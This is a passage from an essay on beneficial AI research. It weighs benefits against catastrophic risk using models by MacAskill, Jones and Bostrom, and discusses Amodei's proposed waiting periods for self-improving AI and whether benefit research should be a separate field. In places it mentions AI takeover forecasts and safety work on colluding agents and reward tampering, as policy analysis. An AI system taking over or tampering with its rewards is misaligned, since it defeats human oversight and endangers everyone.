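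In the model, responsible innovation means only searching for harms. Stilgoe and colleagues' practices are broader, because one of them, reflexivity, includes asking what a project is for. But a firm has even less reason to ask that question than to search for harms if the answer might be to build something less profitable.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Responsible innovation mostly concerns one technology at a time. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) looks at how technologies affect one another. It proposes that funders and governments speed up technologies that reduce risk, and in some cases delay or stop those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, and the paper tries to make it usable in ordinary research policy. The journal version is called *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

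In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on the same work, Sandberg describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing its source, as a vaccine does for a pathogen. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels, and the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. Public support helped start this process, which makes solar power the best evidence that a deliberate effort can change the order in which technologies are developed.

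Sandberg prefers speeding up good technologies to banning bad ones. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and widely wanted, and even the more successful bans have not stopped everyone. Speeding up a good technology also needs less agreement than a ban. Suppose ten funders each independently have a 20% chance of recognising a good defensive project. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if ten laboratories each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous technology is safe to release, there is also an 89% chance that at least one of them makes that mistake.

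The approach also depends on knowing in advance which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth bombers. Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies, such as AI, especially hard to judge. He thinks the case for the approach is clearest within AI research, where methods for making powerful systems safe should be ready before the systems are. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as AI takes over more AI research, capabilities may speed up more than safety, because safety is harder to measure.

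*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defensive technologies can prevent catastrophe on their own, because they would have to work in every relevant domain. A country with excellent cyber defences and a universal flu vaccine could still be vulnerable to some other weapon. Defences such as the vaccine may still be worth building, but this is a good argument against relying on them alone.

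Differential technology development has a more basic limit as a way to choose beneficial AI. It favours technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies, so it would give no priority to a cheap reading tutor or a cure for an ancient disease. Sandbrink and colleagues present it as one approach among several, which seems right.

### Paying for benefits in advance

Nielsen (2024), a physicist and science writer, describes the remaining problem as how to align the institutions of a liberal society, especially its markets, with differential technology development. The same question arises for benefits unrelated to risk. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that policymakers decide whether to steer AI towards uses such as treatments for neglected diseases, which companies have little reason to develop because the patients can't pay much.

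An advance purchase commitment is one way to create a market for such products. A donor promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or to top up its price, if it meets a set standard. The donor pays only if somebody delivers the product, whereas a grant funds researchers whether or not they succeed.

In the best-known example, donors committed $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries also caught up with the rest of the world faster than it did for rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. But companies were already close to finishing the first pneumococcal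 vaccines, so this is better evidence that commitments get products to people than that they lead companies to develop new ones.

For AI, the most relevant evidence comes from prizes. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access to AI, cites the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, as a model. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The challenge was a success, but nobody knows how many of the teams would have built similar systems without the prize.

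### Ranking three projects

Suppose a company can afford one of three projects, each costing $10 million. The figures are invented.

The malaria tool reads blood samples with a phone. Clinics in poor countries would use it on 4 million patients and can pay $1 per patient, but the better diagnosis is worth $20 more to each patient than current care. The call-centre system answers customers without staff. Its buyers save $100 million in wages and pay the developer $60 million. Dismissed workers lose $45 million before they find comparable jobs, and customers waste time worth $15 million. The software-flaw finder brings in $30 million. It saves its buyers $40 million in losses from ordinary break-ins and saves other people $25 million, but criminals who obtain it do $10 million of damage.

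Private return is what the developer earns after costs. Social return adds up everyone's gains and losses, so payments between parties cancel out. It leaves out the risk of a major attack that shuts down hospitals and power stations. If nobody builds the flaw finder, such an attack has a 2% chance of happening over the next decade.

| Project | Private return ($ million) | Social return ($ million) | Change in chance of a major attack |
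|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria tool | −6 | 70 | None |
| Call-centre system | 50 | 30 | None |
| Flaw finder | 20 | 45 | −0.5 points if defenders get it first, +0.5 points if everyone gets it at once |

A company that maximised profit would choose the call-centre system, which has the lowest social return. The malaria tool has the highest social return and would lose money. Someone who cared only about risk would choose the flaw finder if they could control who got it first, and either of the other projects if they couldn't. The flaw finder's social return is $25 million below the malaria tool's. If a major attack would cost $5 billion, reducing its probability by half a percentage point would make up the difference.

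The malaria tool's first place depends heavily on what clinics already use. Many have cheap rapid tests. If these work well enough that the tool adds only $5 of value per patient, its social return falls to $10 million and it drops to last place. A funder should therefore find out what clinics use now before promising money.

If the tool is worth $20 per patient, a donor could promise to add $2 per patient to the $1 that clinics pay. The developer would then earn $2 million after costs, so a charity or a small company might build it. A company that could put the same engineers on the call-centre system would want to earn $50 million, so the donor would have to add $14 per patient. The donor would then pay $56 million in total, which is still less than the tool would be worth to patients.

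The donor would also have to decide which mistakes to tolerate from the tool. McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, interviewed a software specialist at a medical regulator and three members of a team that develops medical devices. The team's data scientist said that for a slow disease, a missed case may matter less than a false alarm, because the patient will come back next year. Malaria can kill within days, so a commitment to buy malaria tools should be much stricter about missed cases. The regulator's specialist said that a narrow purpose makes safety easier to prove, which favors a tool that diagnoses one disease, while a device for "all aspects of diabetes" might need 20 years of evidence. The interviewees also stressed trials in working clinics, because parts that perform well separately may not do so together.

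The call-centre system needs no subsidy, but its design could change. If the company consulted agents and customers early, as responsible innovation recommends, they might ask for software that suggests replies to human agents. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied such a tool among more than 5,000 agents and found that it helped them resolve about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced. This tool is closer to pro-worker AI, though a company could use the extra productivity to employ fewer agents.

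For the flaw finder, the most important choice is who gets access first. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warns that false alarms from defensive AI can overwhelm the people who must respond to them, so defenders need time and staff as well as the software. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests measures such as tax incentives for operators of critical infrastructure that adopt defensive tools. If giving hospitals and utilities a head start cost the developer $8 million in lost sales, its private return would fall from $20 million to $12 million, and it might prefer to sell to everyone at once. A government could cover the $8 million. The chance of a major attack would then be 1.5% instead of 2.5%, a difference worth $50 million if the attack would cost $5 billion.

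## Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Whether the flaw finder deserved priority over the malaria tool depended on what a major attack would cost. A figure such as $5 billion makes sense for damage that a country can repair. A catastrophe that kills everyone is much harder to price, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits that had made the risk seem worth taking.

Philosophers and economists have built simple models of how much extra risk a benefit could justify. Their answers range from almost none to 97%, mostly because they count different things as benefits.

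### Survival and flourishing

Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues, considers the value of the whole future. Let S be the chance that humanity survives the catastrophes it may soon face. Let F be how good the future will be if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. Then

expected value ≈ S × F

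Suppose the probability of survival (S) is 0.8 and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 0.1, where a perfect future is 1. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future perfect without changing the risk would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

The formula also implies how much extinction risk an improvement in F would justify. If a project raised F from 0.1 to 0.12, S could fall from 0.8 to 0.67 before the project did more harm than good. That is 13 extra percentage points of extinction risk for what looks like a small improvement. If F started at 0.5, the same 0.02 increase would justify only about 3 points. On this model, someone who expects the future to be poor should take bigger risks to improve it. The formula gives no special weight to the eight billion people who would die if the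 gamble failed, and who might object to taking it.

Since a funder can't buy a perfect future, the choice between the two problems should depend on how much good the next dollar does, not on the ratio of 36 between their sizes. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the expected value, while raising F by one point adds 0.008. Money should therefore go to survival only if it would add more than eight times as many points to survival as to F.

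That depends on tractability (how far a given effort moves S or F) and neglectedness (how little others are already doing). Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. MacAskill argues that flourishing is likely to stay neglected, since almost everyone has a selfish reason to avoid extinction but few have a selfish reason to turn a good future into the best possible one.

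Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends a hypothetical $1 billion a year on survival and $50 million on flourishing, and that each doubling of either budget buys a one-percentage-point improvement. The next million dollars would buy 20 times as many points of flourishing as of survival, each worth eight times as much, so spending it on flourishing would do 160 times as much good. But if a doubling bought only a hundredth of a point of flourishing, it would do only 1.6 times as much good. An advantage in scale can therefore nearly disappear if progress is much harder to buy. Forethought concludes only that the two causes have comparable priority.

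The strongest objection to working on flourishing is that it seems less tractable than preventing catastrophe. A researcher can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but it is far less clear what anyone could do today to make life better in a thousand years. Later events might also undo whatever they achieved. MacAskill replies that several plausible events in the near future would have lasting and predictable effects. For instance, a constitution enforced by AI systems might outlast any that depends on people. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that later events would undo the work, but a funder would still have to know which constitution to support.

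Another objection is that the formula gives very different results depending on how close to ideal one considers a peaceful, prosperous world. MacAskill and colleagues think that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that even common-sense utopias would miss most of what is possible. Whether that is true depends partly on how the ingredients of a good future combine. If a future scores 0.6 on each of five things that matter, its value is 0.6 if the scores are averaged but only 0.08 if they are multiplied.

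| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.3 |

A future can also have negative value, as might a permanent dictatorship that used AI to torture its subjects. If F averaged −0.1, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.1. The possibility of such futures makes improving F more urgent, but much of the improvement would come from preventing terrible uses of AI, which already counts as safety research under the broad definition. The ratio of 36 is therefore a weak basis for a separate field devoted to benefits.

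### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for higher incomes. In the simplest model that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, presents, society decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone each year. It should keep going as long as

δ × v ≤ g

v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because people's choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society loses the equivalent of 6% of consumption from another year of AI and gains 10%, so it should continue. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones made up both values of δ, but few people could confidently say which is closer to the truth.

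As people get richer, v rises, because their lives get better while each extra dollar matters less. With δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

| γ | What each doubling of consumption adds | Years of AI growth | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 | 33% |
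| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, the log utility Korinek and Stiglitz used for their planner, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, it should stop after less than five years.

The difference arises because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and today's wellbeing set at 6, even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only to 7. If incomes would otherwise not grow, people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring them much of the same gain without the risk. Taking this growth into account, Jones lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7%.

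He also considers an AI that lengthens lives. In this version, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. In the hopeful case, AI halves that rate and life expectancy rises to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
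|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich. Extra money is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Extinction also takes away years of life, so one can weigh that loss directly against the gain from longer lives. A cure for cancer is therefore a much better reason to take risks with AI than cheaper consumer goods.

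With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because humanity has more to lose. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because so many future people would live longer. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year but everyone lives twice as long, so the population doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% chance of extinction.

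I would not be surprised

 if most people refused that bet. Jones points out that the model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as no worse than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, while many people think extinction is worse. The acceptable risk also differs between people. Someone poor has more to gain from growth and might take a gamble that a rich person would refuse, but an extinction would kill them both.

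The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, the original code had missed some of the best solutions, and pausing is sometimes worthwhile after all.

### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on whether to wait before building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

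In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it with a risk x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Launching later is also an option, and the risk may fall in the meantime. Suppose it starts at 20% and safety researchers cut the remaining risk by 10% a year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from other causes, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people lose their chance of survival during that year. The best delay is only eight months. If the risk started at 50%, the first year of waiting would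 lower it by about 5 points, while just over 1% of people would die who would have survived a launch, and the best delay would be 9.4 years. Waiting is pointless if safety research makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

The assumed death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. Most people alive today will die decades from now. With a realistic death rate, the best delay in the 20% case would be roughly ten years instead of eight months. This large change supports Bostrom's advice not to fixate on his specific numbers.

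Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good late, once researchers can study the actual system. In one version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after such a system exists, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5% and 1.3 years if it starts at 20%. Both pauses end when Bostrom assumes the decline in risk slows, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

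Bostrom also finds that it may be better to keep testing the system, and launch sooner if it passes, than to pause for a fixed time. In one scenario, testing increases the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk.

Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom says the figure concerns life expectancy and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. He notes that few people would even take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Later versions of his model therefore give less value to years added to an already long life. But in these versions, with a 3% discount rate and life after superintelligence twice as good as life now, launching immediately is still the best choice at a 50% risk if safety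 isn't improving.

A more basic objection is that Bostrom leaves out people who don't exist yet. If humanity could last a million years, a ten-year delay would take up about a thousandth of one per cent of its future, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced extinction risk only slightly. Bostrom accepts that counting future people, a view he defended in 2003, can favor very long delays, and he doesn't claim that his new paper settles the matter. Still, his narrower focus on people alive today is hard to dismiss, since the people who would die during a delay already exist and some of them are ill.

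People also disagree about timing. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people can wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

Bostrom warns that pauses can backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may be less willing to pause when it matters. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and a stock of unused computing power could make progress more sudden when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks this is likely, because AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm and a pause would probably end it. If that is right, the harm from a pause is much greater than the deaths that occur during it.

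### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a much shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that its capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

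Under this limit, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei suggested a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic will start with 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

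A 60-day wait for each model could delay superintelligence by more than 60 days, because several generations of models would have to wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a total delay of about four months, or 37 days under Anthropic's 14-day version. Researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

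Taking 126 days as the delay, one can work out roughly what the proposal would have to achieve to be worthwhile.

| Model | Cost of the delay | Reduction in extinction risk that would justify it | What one would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and flourishing | Almost nothing, if the future is long | Almost any | Whether waiting changes who builds powerful AI first, and so how good the future is |
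| Jones | About 2.7% less consumption in later years | Up to about half a percentage point, or slightly more if AI lengthens lives | How much AI speeds up growth and lowers death rates, and the value of γ |
| Bostrom | About 21 million deaths | About 0.2 percentage points | How fast safety work lowers the risk during the wait |

The figure for Jones assumes that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, and the one for Bostrom uses today's death rate and a starting risk of 20%. On Bostrom's approach, waiting is worthwhile if safety researchers can cut the remaining risk by more than about 3% a year. That rate seems easy to reach, though nobody can reliably measure whether researchers are reaching it.

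In the survival-and-flourishing model, the delay itself loses almost no value, but its side effects can change the result. Suppose the wait raised S from 0.8 to 0.805 but helped an authoritarian state catch up, which lowered F from 0.1 to 0.099. The expected value would fall slightly, from 0.08 to 0.0797. Amodei gives the risk of authoritarian states catching up as one reason for rejecting a full pause.

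He also objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds of disaster, because developers and governments can change those odds. This is a fair criticism of Jones's model, which takes the risk as given. Bostrom lets the risk fall over time, but his model treats 60 days a company spends looking for dangerous behaviour the same as 60 days it spends preparing a product launch. The benefit of Amodei's proposal depends largely on how companies use that time.

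Most of the direct critics think the wait is too short. In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal would add far less time than that. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, more than the United States' lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

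The urgency depends on how soon the danger arrives. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, four months would be a large part of the time left, but still might not be enough to solve the problem. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

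Besides lengthening the wait, a company could register each version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety testing until the wait is over, as annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The wait could last a fixed number of days or until the model met some condition. Bostrom's results support using a condition, since a fixed wait delays a safe model for as long as a dangerous one. But a fixed number of days is much easier to enforce, and a company under commercial pressure might persuade itself that its model had met the condition.

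*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, focuses on that pressure. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company winning the race. The November proposal partly answers him because it would give the government power to block dangerous models and extend the wait. Until such a law passes, Anthropic sets the wait for its own models, and it has chosen less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends.

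## Should beneficial AI be a research programme of its own?

Amodei's proposed wait would give researchers 60 to 90 days to look for dangers in a new model. Nobody has the job of using that time to work out how much good the model could do, and for whom. Doctors, economists and psychologists each study part of that question, usually after the release. Some researchers think the question needs its own agenda, but they disagree about where that agenda belongs.

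### Three arrangements

In a joint field, the same researchers would study a system's harms and benefits and judge it by its net effect. This was roughly the plan in 2015, when the open letter asked for AI that was both robust and beneficial.

Research on beneficial AI could also be a branch of alignment research. *Positive Alignment* takes this view and presents its programme as a complement to safety work.

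A separate programme would have its own questions, methods, funding and measures of success. O'Keefe came closest to proposing one in 2020, under the name "AI Benefits", but he meant work that would advise AI laboratories, not a new academic field.

| Arrangement | What researchers would do with an AI maths tutor | When they would call it a success |
|---|---|---|
| Joint field | Count what pupils gain from it and what goes wrong | The gains outweigh the harms |
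| Branch of alignment | Train the model to teach well and test whether it does | The model reliably behaves like a good teacher |
| Separate programme | Compare it with human tutors, smaller classes and no change | Pupils learn more than they otherwise would, with or without AI |

Making beneficial AI a separate programme matters most when something other than AI would work better. If human tutors helped pupils more than an AI tutor at the same price, an alignment team would probably try to improve the model, while a separate programme could advise the school to hire the human tutors.

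### The case for separation

The argument for a separate programme starts from the premise that preventing harm does not produce benefit. Laukkonen and colleagues hold this view, and the definition of safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend implies it. American drug law illustrates what can happen when regulators check only for harm. From 1938 companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but until 1962 Congress did not require evidence that it worked. Reviewers then assessed about 3,400 products that had reached the market between those years and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

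But a separate aim doesn't need separate researchers. Congress gave both questions to the same agency, and one trial can often answer both, since cures and side effects are both measured against the same control group. An advocate of separation could reply that the agency took up the second question systematically only when the law required it to. That is a good argument for assigning the work to someone, but it doesn't settle who should do it.

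A second premise is that the two kinds of research need different methods and expertise. Laukkonen and colleagues want measures of flourishing developed with the same technical care as safety researchers' many tests for failure, including HarmBench, which covers 510 harmful behaviours.

Statistics give another reason to think the methods differ. Suppose pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 15 and the tutor adds 2 marks on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, researchers need roughly

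16 × (15 ÷ 2)² = 900 pupils in each group

An ordinary trial is much better suited to measuring common benefits than to finding rare harms. Suppose the tutor also draws one pupil in 10,000 into a serious delusion. A trial with 900 users would probably include no such case, and seeing none would only show that the rate is likely to be below one in 300. To find the harm, researchers would have to search a huge number of conversations or try to provoke it.

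Beneficial AI and AI safety overlap more in their tools for training models. As Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge, preference training works the same way whatever values it instils, and developers can use written principles to teach virtues as well as prohibitions. So the premise is fairly strong for measuring benefit but weak for building beneficial models.

Some writers also support the premise that benefit research is neglected. MacAskill makes the claim about the long-term future, and Laukkonen and colleagues make it about alignment. Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, said he signed the open letter partly because AI researchers defined "useful" as performing a task, such as translation or driving, rather than having a good effect on the world. Better translation helps the people who need it, but it also affects translators and anyone who relies on a faulty translation.

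Safety research was also neglected in 2015, which was another of Sandberg's reasons for signing. It then grew into a field of its own, while research on AI's benefits did not. This suggests that a joint field can easily neglect benefits. But this is only one case, and the threat of catastrophe would probably have drawn people and money to safety anyway.

Most of the money that companies and charities spend on useful AI pays for building things, and much less seems to go into finding out whether they help. The largest of the chatbot and loneliness trials described earlier had about 2,000 daily users, although more than a billion people use AI. This is a reply to the possible objection that companies and charities already spend far more on useful AI than anyone spends on safety.

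The last premise is about the boundaries of a field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on sociologists who find that boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's results. Boundaries also help determine who counts as an expert and gets invited to advise governments. These effects strengthen once a field has its own journals, departments and funders. A recognised field of benefit research might therefore give ministers experts to consult about what AI could do for schools, in addition to those they can consult about AI-assisted attacks.

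Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini use this point to argue for integration. They want researchers on bias and privacy to work more closely with researchers on catastrophes, and drawing another boundary could repeat the mistake of separating research groups. But their own definition of AI safety excludes research on flourishing, so another field has to include that research if safety does not.

### The case against

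Adam Smith observed that butchers and bakers provide our dinner out of self-interest. By the same reasoning, AI companies will produce benefits without a research programme to encourage them, because people pay for things that help them. This is often true. A software firm can see for itself whether a coding assistant saves time, so there is little need for a charity to study this.

Markets work less well when buyers can't judge what they are getting, as with the pupils in Turkey who did better in practice with a chatbot and then worse in the exam. Markets also fail to provide benefits that nobody can charge for. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, argue that some valuable scientific datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason or capacity to pay for them. Economists have found other gaps in what markets provide, and a separate programme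 would do best to work only on such gaps.

A more urgent objection, supported by Yampolskiy's argument for alignment, is that unsafe systems could destroy the benefits. If he is right about very capable systems, safety should come first for them. The same doesn't follow for a program that predicts rain, which can help farmers whether or not anyone solves the alignment of superintelligence. The two research programmes also wouldn't always compete for people. An economist who runs trials in villages would probably not otherwise be looking for hidden goals in a neural network. But the research programmes could still compete for ministers' attention, which is harder to expand.

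Much of the research on beneficial AI already takes place in economics, medicine, ethics and human–computer interaction, and most of the best evidence of benefit comes from established fields. For example, radiologists helped run the Swedish screening trial and knew to count interval cancers, which a general "benefits researcher" might not have thought to count.

These fields are less good at comparing a screening tool with a maths tutor, or at applying lessons from one to the other. A network could do both without replacing the fields. J-PAL, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003, organises randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. The economists who run the trials mostly keep their posts at other universities. J-PAL has a common method and its own funding, but its members still publish as economists.

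Critics also worry that "beneficial" is a convenient word for a company that wants to move faster. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, makes the related complaint that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission of benefiting all of humanity before profit. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept that mission and its control of the business. But nine of the foundation's eleven board members also sit on the board of the business, where they have reason to seek higher returns.

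Overlapping boards make it unwise to let a company certify its own benefits, even if they don't prove that the mission has lost out in any particular decision. A research programme could make the label "beneficial" harder to abuse, because a company that applied it to an AI tutor would have to name what the tutor was compared with and show the results. The programme would need researchers who could publish a bad result without losing their funding.

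The remaining objection is that people don't agree on what beneficial AI should aim for. Lin and Harding and Kirk-Giannini have raised it in different forms, and even Laukkonen and colleagues concede that avoiding harm is easier to measure and to justify to people with different values.

A beneficial AI programme should not require complete agreement on what counts as a benefit. Doctors disagree about what health is but agree that a child is better off without malaria. A programme could start with benefits like that one and require every study to name its beneficiaries and its baseline. Companionship and political persuasion would be harder to study, because people disagree about whether the same result is good.

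### What an earlier split suggests

Researchers who study the harms of AI have already split into two communities. AI ethics mostly studies injustice and other harms from systems in use, while AI safety has concentrated on anticipating risks from what models can do. In 2015 Sandberg saw little division between AI and safety researchers, but thought there might be a bigger gap between those working on far-off theoretical problems and those working on present ones.

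*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the gap between AI ethics and AI safety research using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers collected up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review and from the output of 35 organisations and various individual researchers.

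They used software to map which terms appeared together and to group papers by topic, then drew up lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One of them read the abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined. An ethics paper that fitted a risk from the safety list was a sign of overlap.

Ethics researchers were almost alone in studying how algorithms manage workers and whether people can appeal against automated decisions. Almost all the work on agents that collude, improve themselves or face tampering with their reward signals came from safety researchers. Both groups worked on interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, opaque training data and malicious use, but often for different reasons. If a model rejects a loan application, for example, an ethics researcher might ask whether the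 applicant can act on the explanation, while a safety researcher might ask which part of the network produced the rejection.

The language of the two fields has also become more similar, mostly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent change may come from researchers using the same AI writing tools.

They describe four ways of handling the tension. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers avoid the disagreement, for instance by saying they only do technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences and divide up the topics without discussing how the topics interact. In critical bridging, they state where they disagree and collaborate where they can, for example by designing evaluations together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging,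 especially on shared problems.

The main risk of a separate programme for beneficial AI would be compartmentalised coexistence, with safety researchers counting harms and benefit researchers counting gains. Suppose a stricter filter on medical questions stops two more poisoners a year and turns away 3,000 more nurses. The safety team would report the first number and the benefits team the second, but the company has to choose one setting for the filter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that problems at the intersection of such programmes can be neglected, that researchers may reinvent one another's ideas, and that each side may invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does.

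Their study is better evidence of what the two fields work on than of whether the split did any damage. They did not test whether bridging the fields improves research, and abstracts can omit much of what a paper covers. The comparison with a benefits programme is only an analogy, because both fields study harm and lists of risks can't show how much researchers in either field know about benefit.

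### AI for Good and a general strategy

Many projects already apply AI to social problems under the name AI for Good. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has run a summit with that name since 2017. The 2026 summit took place in Geneva in July, while countries debated global governance of AI (Euronews, *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva*, 2026). Laboratories have similar programmes. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab has analysed satellite images for disaster relief, and Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team works with schools, scientists and non-profits.

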